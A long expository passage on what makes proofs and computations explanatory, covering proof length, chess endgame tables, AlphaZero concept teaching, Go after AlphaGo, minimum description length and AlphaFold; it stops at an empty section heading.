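A proof that people can survey may still explain nothing. Anybody can survey the calculation which shows that 355/113 agrees with pi to six decimal places, but Baker sees no explanation in it. William Thurston, a leading geometer, wrote in 1994 that the controversy over the four-colour theorem had little to do with doubts about its truth, and that people wanted to understand why it was true. He thought that the purpose of mathematics is to advance human understanding, and that proving theorems is one way to do this. According to *Accepted proofs* (2023),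 Vladimir Voevodsky, an advocate of proof checkers, said that computer-generated proofs "teach us very little". This is fair for the 200-terabyte proof, but not for Leng's proof, which a computer also found.

Philosophers have tried to define what Thurston wanted. Marc Lange relies on features of a theorem that strike us, such as a symmetry. One of his examples uses the keys of a calculator, with 1, 2, 3 in the bottom row, 4, 5, 6 above it and 7, 8, 9 above that. Type the three digits of any row, column or diagonal and then type them again in reverse, as in 123321 or 147741. There are sixteen such numbers, and 37 divides all of them. Sixteen divisions prove this but leave it looking like a coincidence. A better proof starts from the fact that the three digits are always a, a + d and a + 2d for some a and d. The number is then

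111,111a + 12,210d = 1221 × (91a + 10d),

and 1221 = 33 × 37. The theorem is striking because it finds the same property in sixteen numbers, and this proof derives the property from something else they share. Lange adds that if a theorem has no striking feature, it makes no sense to ask which of its proofs explains it. On his account, then, there may be nothing to explain about 7,825 as opposed to 7,800 or 8,000.

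Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof depends on a property that characterises something mentioned in the theorem, so that the same reasoning with a different property proves a related theorem. Philip Kitcher argued in the 1980s that whether a proof explains depends on mathematics as a whole. On his view, a proof explains if it follows a pattern of argument from the collection that derives the most results from the fewest and strictest patterns. He applied the same test to science.

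### Two proofs of one sum

The formula 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 shows how the last two accounts can disagree. The first proof is by induction. The formula holds for n = 1, since 1 × 2/2 = 1. If it holds for some number k, then adding k + 1 to both sides gives

k(k + 1)/2 + (k + 1) = (k + 1)(k + 2)/2,

so it holds for k + 1 as well, and therefore for every number. The second proof writes the sum twice, once forwards and once backwards:

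1 + 2 + 3 + … + n
n + (n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1

Each of the n columns adds up to n + 1, so twice the sum is n(n + 1).

Most people find the second proof more illuminating, and it is also the more explanatory one on Steiner's account. The proof works because the numbers are evenly spaced, so one row increases from column to column by as much as the other decreases. The same reasoning works for any other even spacing. For 3 + 7 + 11 + 15, each column adds up to 18, so twice the sum is 4 × 18 = 72, and the sum is 36. Induction can also prove a formula for this sum, but only if we already have the formula.

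Kitcher's account instead favours induction, a single pattern that proves an enormous number of theorems about whole numbers, over writing a sum forwards and backwards, which proves only a few. A similar problem affects proofs by search. Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu objected in 2008 that in one large part of algebra a single mechanical method proves every theorem, yet mathematicians don't regard it as explanatory. A SAT solver is another such method, since it handles every puzzle about colouring finitely many numbers in the same way. Kitcher required strict patterns so as to exclude ones that would prove anything, but this requirement doesn't exclude SAT solvers, because their steps are very strict.

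Lange argues that proofs by induction never explain the theorems they prove. If they did, the case n = 1 in the proof above would help to explain the case n = 5. But we can also prove the theorem by starting from n = 5 and using one step to go up and another to go down, and then the case n = 5 would help to explain the case n = 1. Two cases can't help to explain each other, so neither proof explains the theorem. A defender of induction can answer that only the first proof explains it, because the second is clumsier.

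Sceptics doubt that the distinction is sharp. Michael Resnik and David Kushner argued in 1987 that whether a proof explains something depends on the question and on what the person asking wants to know. This fits the example, since someone who wonders how the sum grows from one n to the next may learn more from the induction. Even on this view, the 200-terabyte proof explains little, because it settles only whether a good colouring exists.

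*Explanation* (2023) proposes avoiding these disputes by defining an explanation as a small, fast algorithm together with an input from which it produces a proof. By this definition the triples search is not an explanation, since its input is 68 gigabytes and it takes 13,000 hours to run. But the short calculation about 355/113 is one, so the definition probably gives a necessary condition but not a sufficient one. The definition also raises the question of how short a proof can be.

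### How long the shortest proof can be

No program can calculate a limit on the length of a theorem's shortest proof, just as none can for the proofs that Busy Beaver machines never halt. If we had such a limit for a formal system T, we could decide whether T proves a given statement by checking every sequence of symbols up to that length. Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no program can decide this if T is consistent and includes ordinary arithmetic.

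Only finitely many theorems have a hundred symbols, so there is still a limit on how long their shortest proofs can be. *Upper-Bounding Proof Length with the Busy Beaver* (Lacerda, 2014) relates this limit to the numbers S(n) from the Busy Beaver game. A machine can search for a proof of a given statement and halt when it finds one. If the machine has n states and is still running after S(n) steps, the statement has no proof.

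The length of a proof also depends on the axioms. Kurt Gödel announced in 1936 that moving to a stronger system shortens some proofs by more than any amount fixed in advance, even for theorems that the weaker system can also prove. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski later found a simple argument, and *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) includes a machine-checked version of their theorem, which concerns adding to a system T, as a new axiom, a statement σ that T cannot prove.

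1. Take any statement φ. With σ as an axiom, "σ or φ" has a proof hardly longer than φ itself, because it follows from σ in one step.
2. Without the axiom, T proves "σ or φ" exactly when φ follows from T together with "not σ".
3. Suppose that a program could calculate how much longer proofs in T can be than proofs with the axiom. For any φ, we could work out how long a proof of "σ or φ" in T might have to be, and search all proofs up to that length.
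4. This would decide whether φ follows from T and "not σ". But T with "not σ" is also a consistent system that includes arithmetic, so no program can decide this.

For example, some theorem of T whose shortest proof has n symbols can be proved in fewer than log₂ n symbols once σ is available. If the shortest proof in T had 10³⁰⁰ symbols, the new one would have fewer than a thousand.

The argument doesn't produce a theorem that anyone would care about, but other examples are more concrete. One is the statement "no proof in T of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction", where n is a number with a thousand digits. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) explains that a stronger system which proves T consistent can prove this by substituting n into the general statement, which adds only about as many symbols to the consistency proof as n has digits. Harvey Friedman showed that a proof in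 T itself needs at least n^ε symbols for some fixed ε above zero. If ε were a tenth, that would be more than 10⁹⁹ symbols.

*Hilbert's Program Then and Now* discusses a weak arithmetic in which adding a stronger form of induction shortens some proofs by more than an exponential amount. Adding certain principles about sets of numbers as well makes no significant difference to proof length.

### Pigeons and definitions

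Proofs can also become shorter without any new axioms. If n + 1 pigeons sit in n holes, some hole contains at least two pigeons. In propositional logic, which SAT solvers use, the negation of this statement for 11 pigeons and 10 holes has a variable for each pigeon-hole pair, which is true if that pigeon is in that hole. Eleven clauses require every pigeon to be in some hole, and 550 more forbid any two pigeons from sharing a hole.

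The basic rule for deriving a contradiction from such clauses is resolution. From "x or A" and "not x or B" it derives "A or B", because x is either true or false. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that the length of the shortest resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle grows exponentially with n. Raz's *P ≠ NP, Propositional Proof Complexity, and Resolution Lower Bounds* describes a later result that with n holes and any number of pigeons above n, every resolution proof still has at least about 2^(n^(1/3)) steps. This holds even though the principle becomes more obvious as the number of pigeons grows.

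A person can prove the pigeonhole principle by counting the pigeons and the holes. Resolution cannot express "the number of pigeons in the first five holes", so it has to deal with the arrangements almost one by one. In 1987 Samuel Buss showed that Frege systems, the kind of logic found in textbooks, can express such counts in formulas, and that their proofs of the principle grow in length only as a power of n.

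Stephen Cook had found another way in 1976, which keeps resolution but allows definitions. Take away the last pigeon and the last hole. If one of the remaining pigeons was in the last hole, move it to the hole that the last pigeon has left. If no two pigeons shared a hole before, none do now, and there are n pigeons in n − 1 holes. A proof can describe the new arrangement by defining a new variable for each remaining pigeon i and hole j, which is true if

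pigeon i was in hole j, or pigeon i was in the last hole and the last pigeon was in hole j.

Repeating this leads to two pigeons in one hole, a contradiction. The whole proof has length roughly n⁴, and a person can understand it from the description of a single move.

Heule and colleagues wrote the triples proof in a format that permits such definitions, and they note that it is as powerful as resolution with definitions. But their solver didn't search for useful definitions, and resolution alone could derive nearly everything it recorded. The 200 terabytes are therefore the length of one proof that uses few concepts. Leng and Wesley's theorem can be proved in much less space using averages or linear algebra, and somebody may find a concept that similarly shortens the proof for 7,825.

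It would be very hard to show that no such concept exists. Haken's result covers only one principle in one weak system. Others have since proved exponential lower bounds for some stronger systems, but nobody has proved one for any formula in Frege systems.

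## Chess endgame tables and the ideas of chess engines

A computer can completely search a chess endgame with only a few pieces. Players have had half a century to look for concepts that would make the search unnecessary, and they have found them for the easy endings. For the hard ones, they have a table that lists the right move in every position but doesn't explain why it is right.

### Working backwards from checkmate

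An endgame table covers every legal position with a given set of pieces. For each position it records whether the side to move wins, draws or loses against perfect play, and how long a win takes. In 1965 the mathematician Richard Bellman proposed filling in such tables by working backwards from the end of the game.

1. A program lists every placement of the pieces, once with White to move and once with Black.
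2. It marks the positions in which the side to move is in checkmate.
3. It marks as won every position with a move that leads to one of those.
4. It marks as lost every position in which all legal moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4, each time one half-move further from mate, until a round adds nothing. The remaining positions are draws.

Suppose White has a king on c6 and a queen on g7, Black has a king on c8, and it is Black's move. The black king can go only to b8 or d8, and the queen then mates on b7 or d7 respectively. Step 3 has already marked both resulting positions, so step 4 marks this one as lost. In the next round, the program marks as won every position from which White can reach this one, such as the one with White's king on c5. Captures lead to endings with fewer pieces, and promotions replace a pawn with a queen or another piece,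 so the program needs the tables for those endings first.

Checking a finished table is simpler than making it. A position marked as won in n half-moves must have a move to one marked as lost in n − 1, and every other entry must fit its neighbours in a similar way. The numbers fall by one with each move until checkmate, so wrong entries can't pass the check by depending on one another in a circle. But the check still has to cover every position. Hurd's *Formal Verification of Chess Endgame Databases* (2005) carries out the construction inside a theorem prover, so the finished table is itself a theorem about the rules of chess.

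### From seven pieces to eight

There are 368,079 chess positions with three pieces, including both kings, about 26 billion with five and 424 trillion with seven. A team at Moscow State University finished nearly all the seven-piece tables on a supercomputer in 2012, and they filled 140 terabytes. In 2018 Bojun Guo produced a complete set of 18.4 terabytes using a program by Ronald de Man that records the distance to the next capture or pawn move instead of the distance to mate. Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* reports that this took exactly five months on two machines, one of which ran 384 threads at once.

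The longest forced win with seven pieces takes 549 moves. In a tournament it would be a draw, because either player can claim one after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through some long wins that Lewis Stiller found in 1991 in six-piece endings, and wrote that a grandmaster understands the moves no better than someone who learned chess the day before.

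With eight pieces there are about 38 quadrillion positions, and a full set of tables would take up about two petabytes. *Tablebase suggestion*, a chess programming forum post by syzygy (2026), quotes a count of 87 trillion positions for one ending alone (rook, bishop, knight and pawn against bishop and knight). Record wins had roughly doubled in length with each added piece, so people expected an eight-piece win of more than 1,000 moves. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* reports that Marc Bourzutschky worked through the eight-piece endings without pawns and found no win that took more than 584 moves to reach a decisive capture or mate. The seven-piece record on that measure is 517.

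Lichess' *Op1* describes a partial eight-piece table that Bourzutschky and Niklas Fiekas have since put online. The table covers positions in which a white and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote until something is captured, and any capture leads to a seven-piece ending that is already solved, so the program can skip most of the other eight-piece tables. These positions are 1.3 per cent of the total but about half of the eight-piece endings in real games. Lichess doesn't expect full eight-piece tables soon.

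### Two bishops against a knight

Tables have taught people to play some endings better. In 1977 the grandmaster Walter Browne tried to win with a queen against a rook while Ken Thompson of Bell Labs defended with a table. The side with the queen can always win the rook within 31 moves, and textbooks treated the ending as easy, but the table's defence was unfamiliar and Browne failed to win the rook in fifty moves. He studied the ending for a few weeks, tried again, and won the rook on the fiftieth move.

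Two bishops against a knight is a much harder endgame. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defence in which the knight stands diagonally next to a corner, with its king beside it. For more than a century, experts believed that this position was a draw. In 1983 Thompson computed the table, which showed that the bishops win from nearly every starting position, capturing the knight within 66 moves. White, with the bishops, can force Black out of the defensive position, and can do so again when Black sets it up near another corner.

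John Roycroft, an English authority on endgame studies, then tried to learn how to do it. From April 1984 to October 1985 his employer, IBM, lent him to the computer scientist Donald Michie, first in Edinburgh and then at the Turing Institute in Glasgow. He could look up the correct move for any position in Thompson's results. He came to recognise stages in the win, but he found no plan for the long middle part, between Black leaving the corner and the capture of the knight, and he never learned to win reliably against the table's best defence. He published the outcome in 1988 as "Expert Against Oracle".

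This evidence comes from one person, though an unusually well-qualified one who learned from a table of perfect play. It also leaves open whether an easier win exists, because the table always gives the quickest win and a slower one might be much simpler to describe. A 200-move method would break the fifty-move rule, but it would still explain why the bishops win.

### Strategies that people can learn

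Michie and his colleague Ivan Bratko were looking for such methods. Michie argued that a program people can understand has to fall inside a "human window". It cannot need more memory than a person has, as a table does, or more calculation than a person can do, as a deep search does.

Bratko's strategy for king and rook against king, from the 1970s, falls well inside the window. At each move, White takes the first of these aims that a short search shows to be achievable:

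- give mate within two moves,
- use the rook to shrink the area in which the black king can move,
- bring the white king closer,
- make a waiting move that gives nothing away,
- place the rook so that it separates the two kings.

Bratko proved that this method always wins. It can take longer than the table's maximum of 16 moves, but a beginner can learn it in an evening. The five aims can replace a table of tens of thousands of positions because each is a concept that applies to many positions, much as a defined variable shortens the pigeonhole proof.

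Finding such concepts automatically is harder. Around 1980 Ross Quinlan wrote a program that learned decision trees from examples, and used it on the ending of king and rook against king and knight. His trees correctly recognised positions in which the knight's side would lose within a few half-moves, but chess experts could make no sense of them. Alen Shapiro, a student of Michie's, worked on an ending in which a pawn one step from promotion faces a rook. With an expert's help, he first divided the problem into smaller questions that mean something to chess players, such as whether the rook can safely capture the pawn, and then had the program learn a small tree for each. The result was correct and players could read it, but largely because a person had divided up the problem.

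In 2009 a group that included Matej Guid and Bratko had some success with bishop and knight against a bare king, an ending that takes up to 33 moves to win and that many strong players find difficult. Their learning program proposed rules based on the table, and a chess expert corrected it by explaining why a particular move was good. The result was an ordered list of aims, similar to the one for the rook, and chess teachers who looked at it considered it suitable for pupils. The known successes concern endings that people could already win. Nobody has produced a comparable list for two bishops against a knight.

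In the 1990s the grandmaster John Nunn used Thompson's tables, without a learning program, to write three books on endings. The first deals only with rook and pawn against rook, which has five pieces. He made use of the list of positions in which either side would be worse off if it had to move. That ending has only about two hundred of them, and they mark the places where a general rule needs an exception. His books contain many rules that good players use, but covering one common ending takes several hundred pages, and the reader still has to calculate.

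### What compression can and cannot do

The seven-piece tables are far from random. Guo's set averages about a third of a bit per position because, as Lichess notes, similar positions often have similar outcomes. De Man's program places similar positions close together, then repeatedly replaces the most common pair of neighbouring values with a single new symbol. A computer can also easily look up the result of a capture, so when a capture is the best move, the table may store whatever value compresses best, and the computer corrects it when it reads the entry.

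None of this helps a player, since the symbols don't correspond to anything on the board. The tables can also be compressed further. A few thousand lines of code containing the rules of chess and the backward method can generate all 424 trillion entries, so the tables have a tiny K. As with the digits of pi, the difficulty is the time needed to compute the answer from the short description.

The same gap separates a winning move from its justification. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match, Garry Kasparov lost an ending that he could still have drawn on move 66 by retreating his bishop to the corner. Analysts took about thirty years to show convincingly that this was the only drawing move, and the new eight-piece table confirms it. The complete explanation is that White can force a win after any other move, while Black can always hold after this one. Each of those statements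 summarizes a tree of moves and replies. The tree can't contain more distinct positions than the table, but the table contains trillions.

Players normally explain a move by an idea that also matters in other positions, such as that the bishop has to attack the pawns from behind. Such an idea can be useful without justifying the move, because it usually loses in some similar positions, and only the tree of possible continuations shows which ones. For most moves of the 549-move win, nobody has found even an explanation of this kind.

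Nobody has proved that a short set of rules can't reproduce an endgame table. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed that the time needed for perfect play in chess on an n × n board grows exponentially with n, but their proof doesn't apply to these tables because it uses positions in which the number of pieces also grows. Seven pieces on an n × n board can stand in at most about n¹⁴ ways, so the backward method solves those endings in a time that grows only as a power of n. For a single finite table, the best known general way to prove that no short set of rules reproduces it is to try every such set, and there are far too many.

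There is also some evidence that something smaller can replace the tables. The best current chess programs play endings so well that access to the tables improves their results only slightly. They use a fast search and a neural network of up to a few hundred megabytes. The network is thousands of times smaller than the seven-piece tables but still far outside Michie's window.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

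AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess entirely by playing against itself, without any human games. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human concepts can nevertheless be recovered from the numbers inside the network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people don't have and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

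When the network processes a position, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as another list, v, of the same length. Multiplying matching entries and adding up the results gives a score, v·z, for how strongly the concept is present. For a given position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and an inferior line that its search had rejected. They then looked for the v with the smallest total of absolute values for which

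v·z(preferred line, move t) is higher than v·z(rejected line, move t)

at every move t. Keeping the total small makes most entries zero, so that v contains little besides what distinguishes the two lines. For plans that avoid something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

They searched where AlphaZero's games seemed to contain something that human games lack. Using 17,184 positions, they estimated how many independent directions the lists of numbers vary in. In one late layer, the estimate was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for games between grandmasters. They also limited the search to positions where two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move.

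Most of the resulting vectors were useless or familiar, and Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove them. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. For each concept, they collected other positions in which the same v explained AlphaZero's choice, and looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that found the right move in fewer than a fifth of them. They trained this earlier version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. A useful concept had to improve it more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did. Requiring that the earlier version not already know the concept eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The second filter tested whether a concept was new by trying to rebuild v from the main patterns in AlphaZero's games and, separately, from those in human games. Schut and colleagues kept v only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the better match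 however many patterns they used, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates.

Each of the four grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles, first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and main lines, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts, without ever being told what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
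|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose to develop a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, which provokes Black into attacking it by moving a pawn to h6, and only then retreats to e3. The extra pawn move seems to matter little, but a few moves later White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. White is better after this sacrifice because the pawn on h6 leaves the black king exposed, and would be lost without that pawn move. Any club player can follow this explanation, although confirming that the sacrifice works still takes calculation.

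The concept behind that puzzle is harder to state. Schut and colleagues describe it as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve longer-term aims, but they concede that their descriptions may be incomplete. The grandmasters learned from examples, as chess pupils often do, and nobody stated what they had learned in a sentence that would be enough to teach it to someone else.

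The study is small, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept and call it statistically significant. In a cruder test that counts only rises and falls, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in nine. The puzzles before and after may have differed in difficulty. The first round may also have taught the players to look for strange moves, which would raise their scores even if they hadn't learned any particular concept.

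In 1988 Michie proposed a strict standard for this kind of success. A program should be able to teach a person what it has found, and that person should then do better than someone who has studied the same data without the program's help. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) made such a comparison for the network that served as the pupil, but not for the grandmasters. For that, they would have needed a group that studied random AlphaZero positions for the same time. Their preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, described AlphaZero's additional knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The experiment can't support so general a claim, because it tested only concepts that another network could learn from a few examples. The published version calls the result a proof of concept.

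| | Is a given seven-piece position won? | Why does AlphaZero put the bishop on g5? |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the question | The rules of chess and about 49 bits | The rules of chess and one position |
| Cost of finding the answer | Five months of computing for all positions together | AlphaZero's training and a search |
| Cost of checking it | A comparison of every entry with its neighbours | No proof exists; players rely on the judgement of strong engines |
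| Shortest explanation known | For the hardest wins, the backward method and its run | One idea and a few lines of moves |
| Standing of the claim that nothing shorter exists | Only apparent | Does not arise |

### Go players after AlphaGo

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators, and AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play it (*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*). Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that thousands of professionals played from 1950 to 2021, and used a superhuman program to judge each move against the alternatives. The quality of play changed little for decades and rose after AlphaGo.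 Moves that nobody had played before in the same position became more common, and they were more often good.

The review *Computers and chess masters* describes two findings that suggest Go programs, rather than something else, improved play after 2016. Quality began to rise only after a free engine became available in early 2017, almost a year after AlphaGo's match, and younger players improved most. Korean professionals in military service, who had no access to such an engine, did not improve significantly, while their colleagues did. Seeing AlphaGo's games therefore seems to have helped players less than being able to analyse any position with an engine.

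Some of the improvement may come from copying. Professionals' moves have matched engines' moves much more often since 2017, and a player can memorise an opening move without knowing why it works. The rise in new moves suggests that players also learned something more general. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* proposes that people copy an engine's solutions and then maintain them among themselves. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) tested this kind of transmission with volunteers who learned a problem-solving strategy from earlier participants. Strategies that a machine had discovered survived if people could learn them, would rarely have found them alone, and gained a clear advantage from them. A win that takes 549 unexplained moves does not meet the first condition, because people cannot learn it.

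*AI Finds A Way* (2026) suggests that learning may become easier now that language models can explain their moves in English. But a fluent explanation may have little to do with how the model chose the move, so a player would still need to test it on new positions, as Schut and colleagues did.

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, examined the kinds of positions professionals now play. They treated groups of stones and disputed areas as points in a network. To measure the links, they had an engine estimate who would end up owning each part of the board, placed an extra stone at random, and recorded which estimates changed together. They use the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, which they call tension, to measure how far a single move can affect the whole board. Tension in professional games was stable from 1980 to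 2007, rose from 2008, was highest between 2016 and 2019, and has remained above its pre-2008 level.

The rise therefore started eight years before AlphaGo, around the time the first strong programs based on random simulated games appeared, so the timing does not fully support the title. High tension is not in itself a sign of skill. Beginners' games have more of it than masters' games because beginners leave many fights unsettled. The professionals' games also resemble the engines' games in that their tension comes from coordination across the whole board.

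Professionals also make more mistakes as fights accumulate in the later middle game, while the engines' error rates seem to stay low throughout. No human player has reached a rating of 3,900 on the scale that *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* uses, but AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo, reached 5,185. A player rated 3,900 could expect to win about one game in 1,600 against it.

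## Protein structures predicted without a short theory

To someone who only looks things up, an astronomer's table of planetary positions is much like a chess endgame table, a list of right answers without reasons. A table of Mars's position in the sky every night for a century, to a sixtieth of a degree, has about 36,500 entries and takes up about a million bits. A short program that applies Newton's laws can calculate all of them from the mass, position and velocity of the Sun and the eight planets. Those are 63 numbers, or about 2,500 bits at 40 bits each. The same program and numbers also produce the tables for the other planets.

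If explaining means compressing, Newton explained the planets because he replaced many observations with a few laws. Proteins are a hard test of that idea, because a program now predicts their shapes very accurately but nobody has a short theory that does the same.

### A rule for choosing hypotheses

In 1978 Jorma Rissanen turned the idea into a rule, the minimum description length principle. As Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, the simplest version picks the hypothesis H that minimises

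L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the number needed to describe the data D once we know the hypothesis. The second part mostly records the hypothesis's errors.

Suppose we hang one to eight equal weights on a spring and measure its length in millimetres as 83, 110, 142, 175, 201, 232, 264 and 291. Every reading is below 1,024, so each takes ten bits. A lookup table lists all eight readings. The line "52 plus 30 for each weight" needs two numbers, and its errors of 1, −2, 0, 3, −1, 0, 2 and −1 take three bits each. A third hypothesis is that the spring is always 187 millimetres long, which gives errors from −104 to 104 that take eight bits each.

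| Hypothesis | L(H) | L(D given H) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 187 | 10 | 64 | 74 |
| The line | 20 | 24 | 44 |
| The lookup table | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The line gives the shorter description, and it also predicts a length of 322 for nine weights, which the table doesn't cover. A curve complicated enough to pass through all eight points would be no shorter than the table, because it would need eight coefficients. With only the first two readings, the table would be shorter, at 20 bits to the line's 26. A law shortens the description only when it covers enough data to offset its own length.

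The rule has a weakness, which Grünwald acknowledges. L(H) depends on the code used to write hypotheses, much as K depends on the choice of computer. Someone could devise a code in which a single bit stands for this lookup table, and the rule would then select the table. Rissanen later avoided much of the problem by replacing the two-part code with a single code for the data.

### Fewer facts, fewer patterns

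Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, proposed something similar as the essence of scientific explanation. Gases approximately obey the Boyle–Charles law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature. They also obey Graham's law of diffusion, and each gas has a characteristic specific heat. The kinetic theory derives all three facts from the single fact that gases consist of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. Friedman says that if the theory yielded only the Boyle–Charles law, we would have replaced one brute fact with another. It increases our understanding because it leaves us fewer facts to accept without a reason, and the same laws of mechanics also cover planetary orbits and falling bodies.

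Counting facts is hard because anyone can join four laws with "and" and call the result one law. Friedman answers that such a law still splits into parts that scientists could accept on separate evidence, although he admits he has little to say about what makes evidence separate. Philip Kitcher found technical faults in Friedman's definition. *Explanation = Unification?* (2022) argues that a change to Friedman's account meets Kitcher's objection but that other serious objections remain.

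Kitcher instead counts patterns of argument, as he does in his account of mathematical proof, and looks for the fewest that yield the most conclusions. In his *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, a pattern is an argument with blanks and instructions for filling them. For example, "Organisms with two copies of A develop P" becomes a statement about sickle-cell anaemia when A is replaced with the right gene variant and P with the right trait.

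Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* (2019) applies the idea to the person who understands. Students who have crammed for a logic exam may be able to recite a thirty-step proof that their teacher couldn't. The teacher remembers a few basic facts and methods and can rebuild that proof and many others from them. Wilkenfeld holds that one person understands something better than another to the extent that they can produce more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate description. He borrows the two-part rule to define "shorter".

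### A compressed file and a flagpole

A compressed file is much shorter than the novel it encodes, but nobody understands the novel better by looking at the file. Wilkenfeld replies that a person must be able to unpack the description in their head, which they can't do with a file. For the same reason, someone who only knows which button starts a program doesn't understand much about its results. This reply deals with the file, but it means that understanding depends on what people can do with a description, which varies with their training, as well as on the number of bits.

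When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a flagpole ten metres high casts a ten-metre shadow on flat ground. We can calculate either length from the other, and a table of poles and shadows is equally compressible either way. But the height of the pole explains the length of the shadow, and the shadow doesn't explain the pole. Similarly, a falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't explain it. In the 1960s, Sylvain Bromberger used asymmetries like these to argue against Carl Hempel's view that scientists explain a fact by deriving it from laws.

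Kitcher replies that we can explain the size of almost anything, from towers to stars, by describing how it came into being and what has happened to it since. Accepting derivations from shadows as well would add a pattern but no new conclusions, and accepting only those derivations would lose the sizes of all objects that cast no shadow. Kitcher also considers the objection that every object would cast a shadow under suitable conditions. Somebody would have to coat transparent glass, for example, or unroll an embryo's gut. He concludes that "would cast a shadow under suitable conditions" is really a long list of different properties joined by "or", which doesn't count as one pattern.

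This is persuasive about shadows, but it requires us to know in advance which properties are natural and which are artificial lists. The code for L(H) has the same difficulty, because anything can be short if we choose the vocabulary to suit it.

Many philosophers think that explaining an event means identifying its causes, however long the account turns out to be. On this view, a pole explains its shadow and not the reverse because the pole blocks the light, whereas the shadow doesn't produce the pole. Wilkenfeld considers his six-year-old daughter, who knows why he is late when he tells her that a meeting ran long, although she has compressed nothing. He answers that his spouse, who has sat in such meetings, can infer more from the same sentence and so understands more. He also points out that mathematical facts have no causes, so explanation can't always consist in identifying causes.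 Kitcher goes further and holds that we regard one thing as the cause of another because our best system of derivations puts them in that order. That is difficult to accept, because poles cast shadows before anyone had such a system.

Causal accounts and compression accounts therefore conflict when the causes are known but their full description is extremely long, as may be true of protein folding.

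### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty common kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can do. Reading the chain's sequence costs a few cents at most, but determining its shape often takes months of laboratory work. Scientists have tried since the 1970s to calculate the shape from the sequence (Nielsen, 2023, *How is AI impacting science?*).

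Since 1994 a competition called CASP has tested these methods every two years on proteins whose shapes are not yet public. The score is roughly the percentage of amino acids in the right place, and through most of the 2010s the winners scored between 30 and 50 on the hardest proteins. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 scored 87. Across all categories, its error for the backbone of the chain was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's error was 2.8 ångströms. DeepMind has since published predictions for 215 million proteins.

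AlphaFold 2 is a neural network with 93 million parameters. Its developers trained it on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined since the 1970s, and on a much larger number of sequences without known structures. The network has some chemistry built in, such as the standard lengths and angles of the bonds within an amino acid. It uses no equation for the forces between atoms, except in an optional clean-up step at the end that hardly affects accuracy. It predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how the protein folds.

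Much of AlphaFold's information comes from evolution. For each protein, the program looks up similar sequences, often the same protein in other species. If two amino acids are far apart in the chain but tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to compensate for a change in the other. These paired changes are good evidence about the shape, but they don't cause it. Evolution preserved the pairs because the shape mattered, so AlphaFold partly infers the shape from one of its effects. Even a complete account of this part of the calculation would not explain why the chain folds as it does.

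There is evidence that the network has learned more than this. In 2022 James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov gave AlphaFold candidate shapes without the related sequences, and found that its confidence in a shape was a good guide to the shape's accuracy. They concluded that it had learned something like an approximate energy function, a measure of how stable a shape is. Other researchers built OpenFold, a near-copy of AlphaFold, and retrained it after removing 95 per cent of the broad classes of protein shape from the data. Nielsen reports that it still did about as well as the first AlphaFold, the best system of 2018. With only 10,000 structures, chosen at random, it did about as well as with the full set. These results would not be possible if the network only looked up similar shapes.

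In 2025 Matthew Masters and colleagues tested several similar programs and AlphaFold 3, a later version that also predicts how proteins bind other molecules. They took a protein that binds ATP, the cell's main energy carrier, and changed the amino acids in the binding pocket so that it should no longer hold ATP. The programs often still put ATP in the same place, so any physics they had learned was not enough to override the patterns from their training data.

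### Counting AlphaFold's bits
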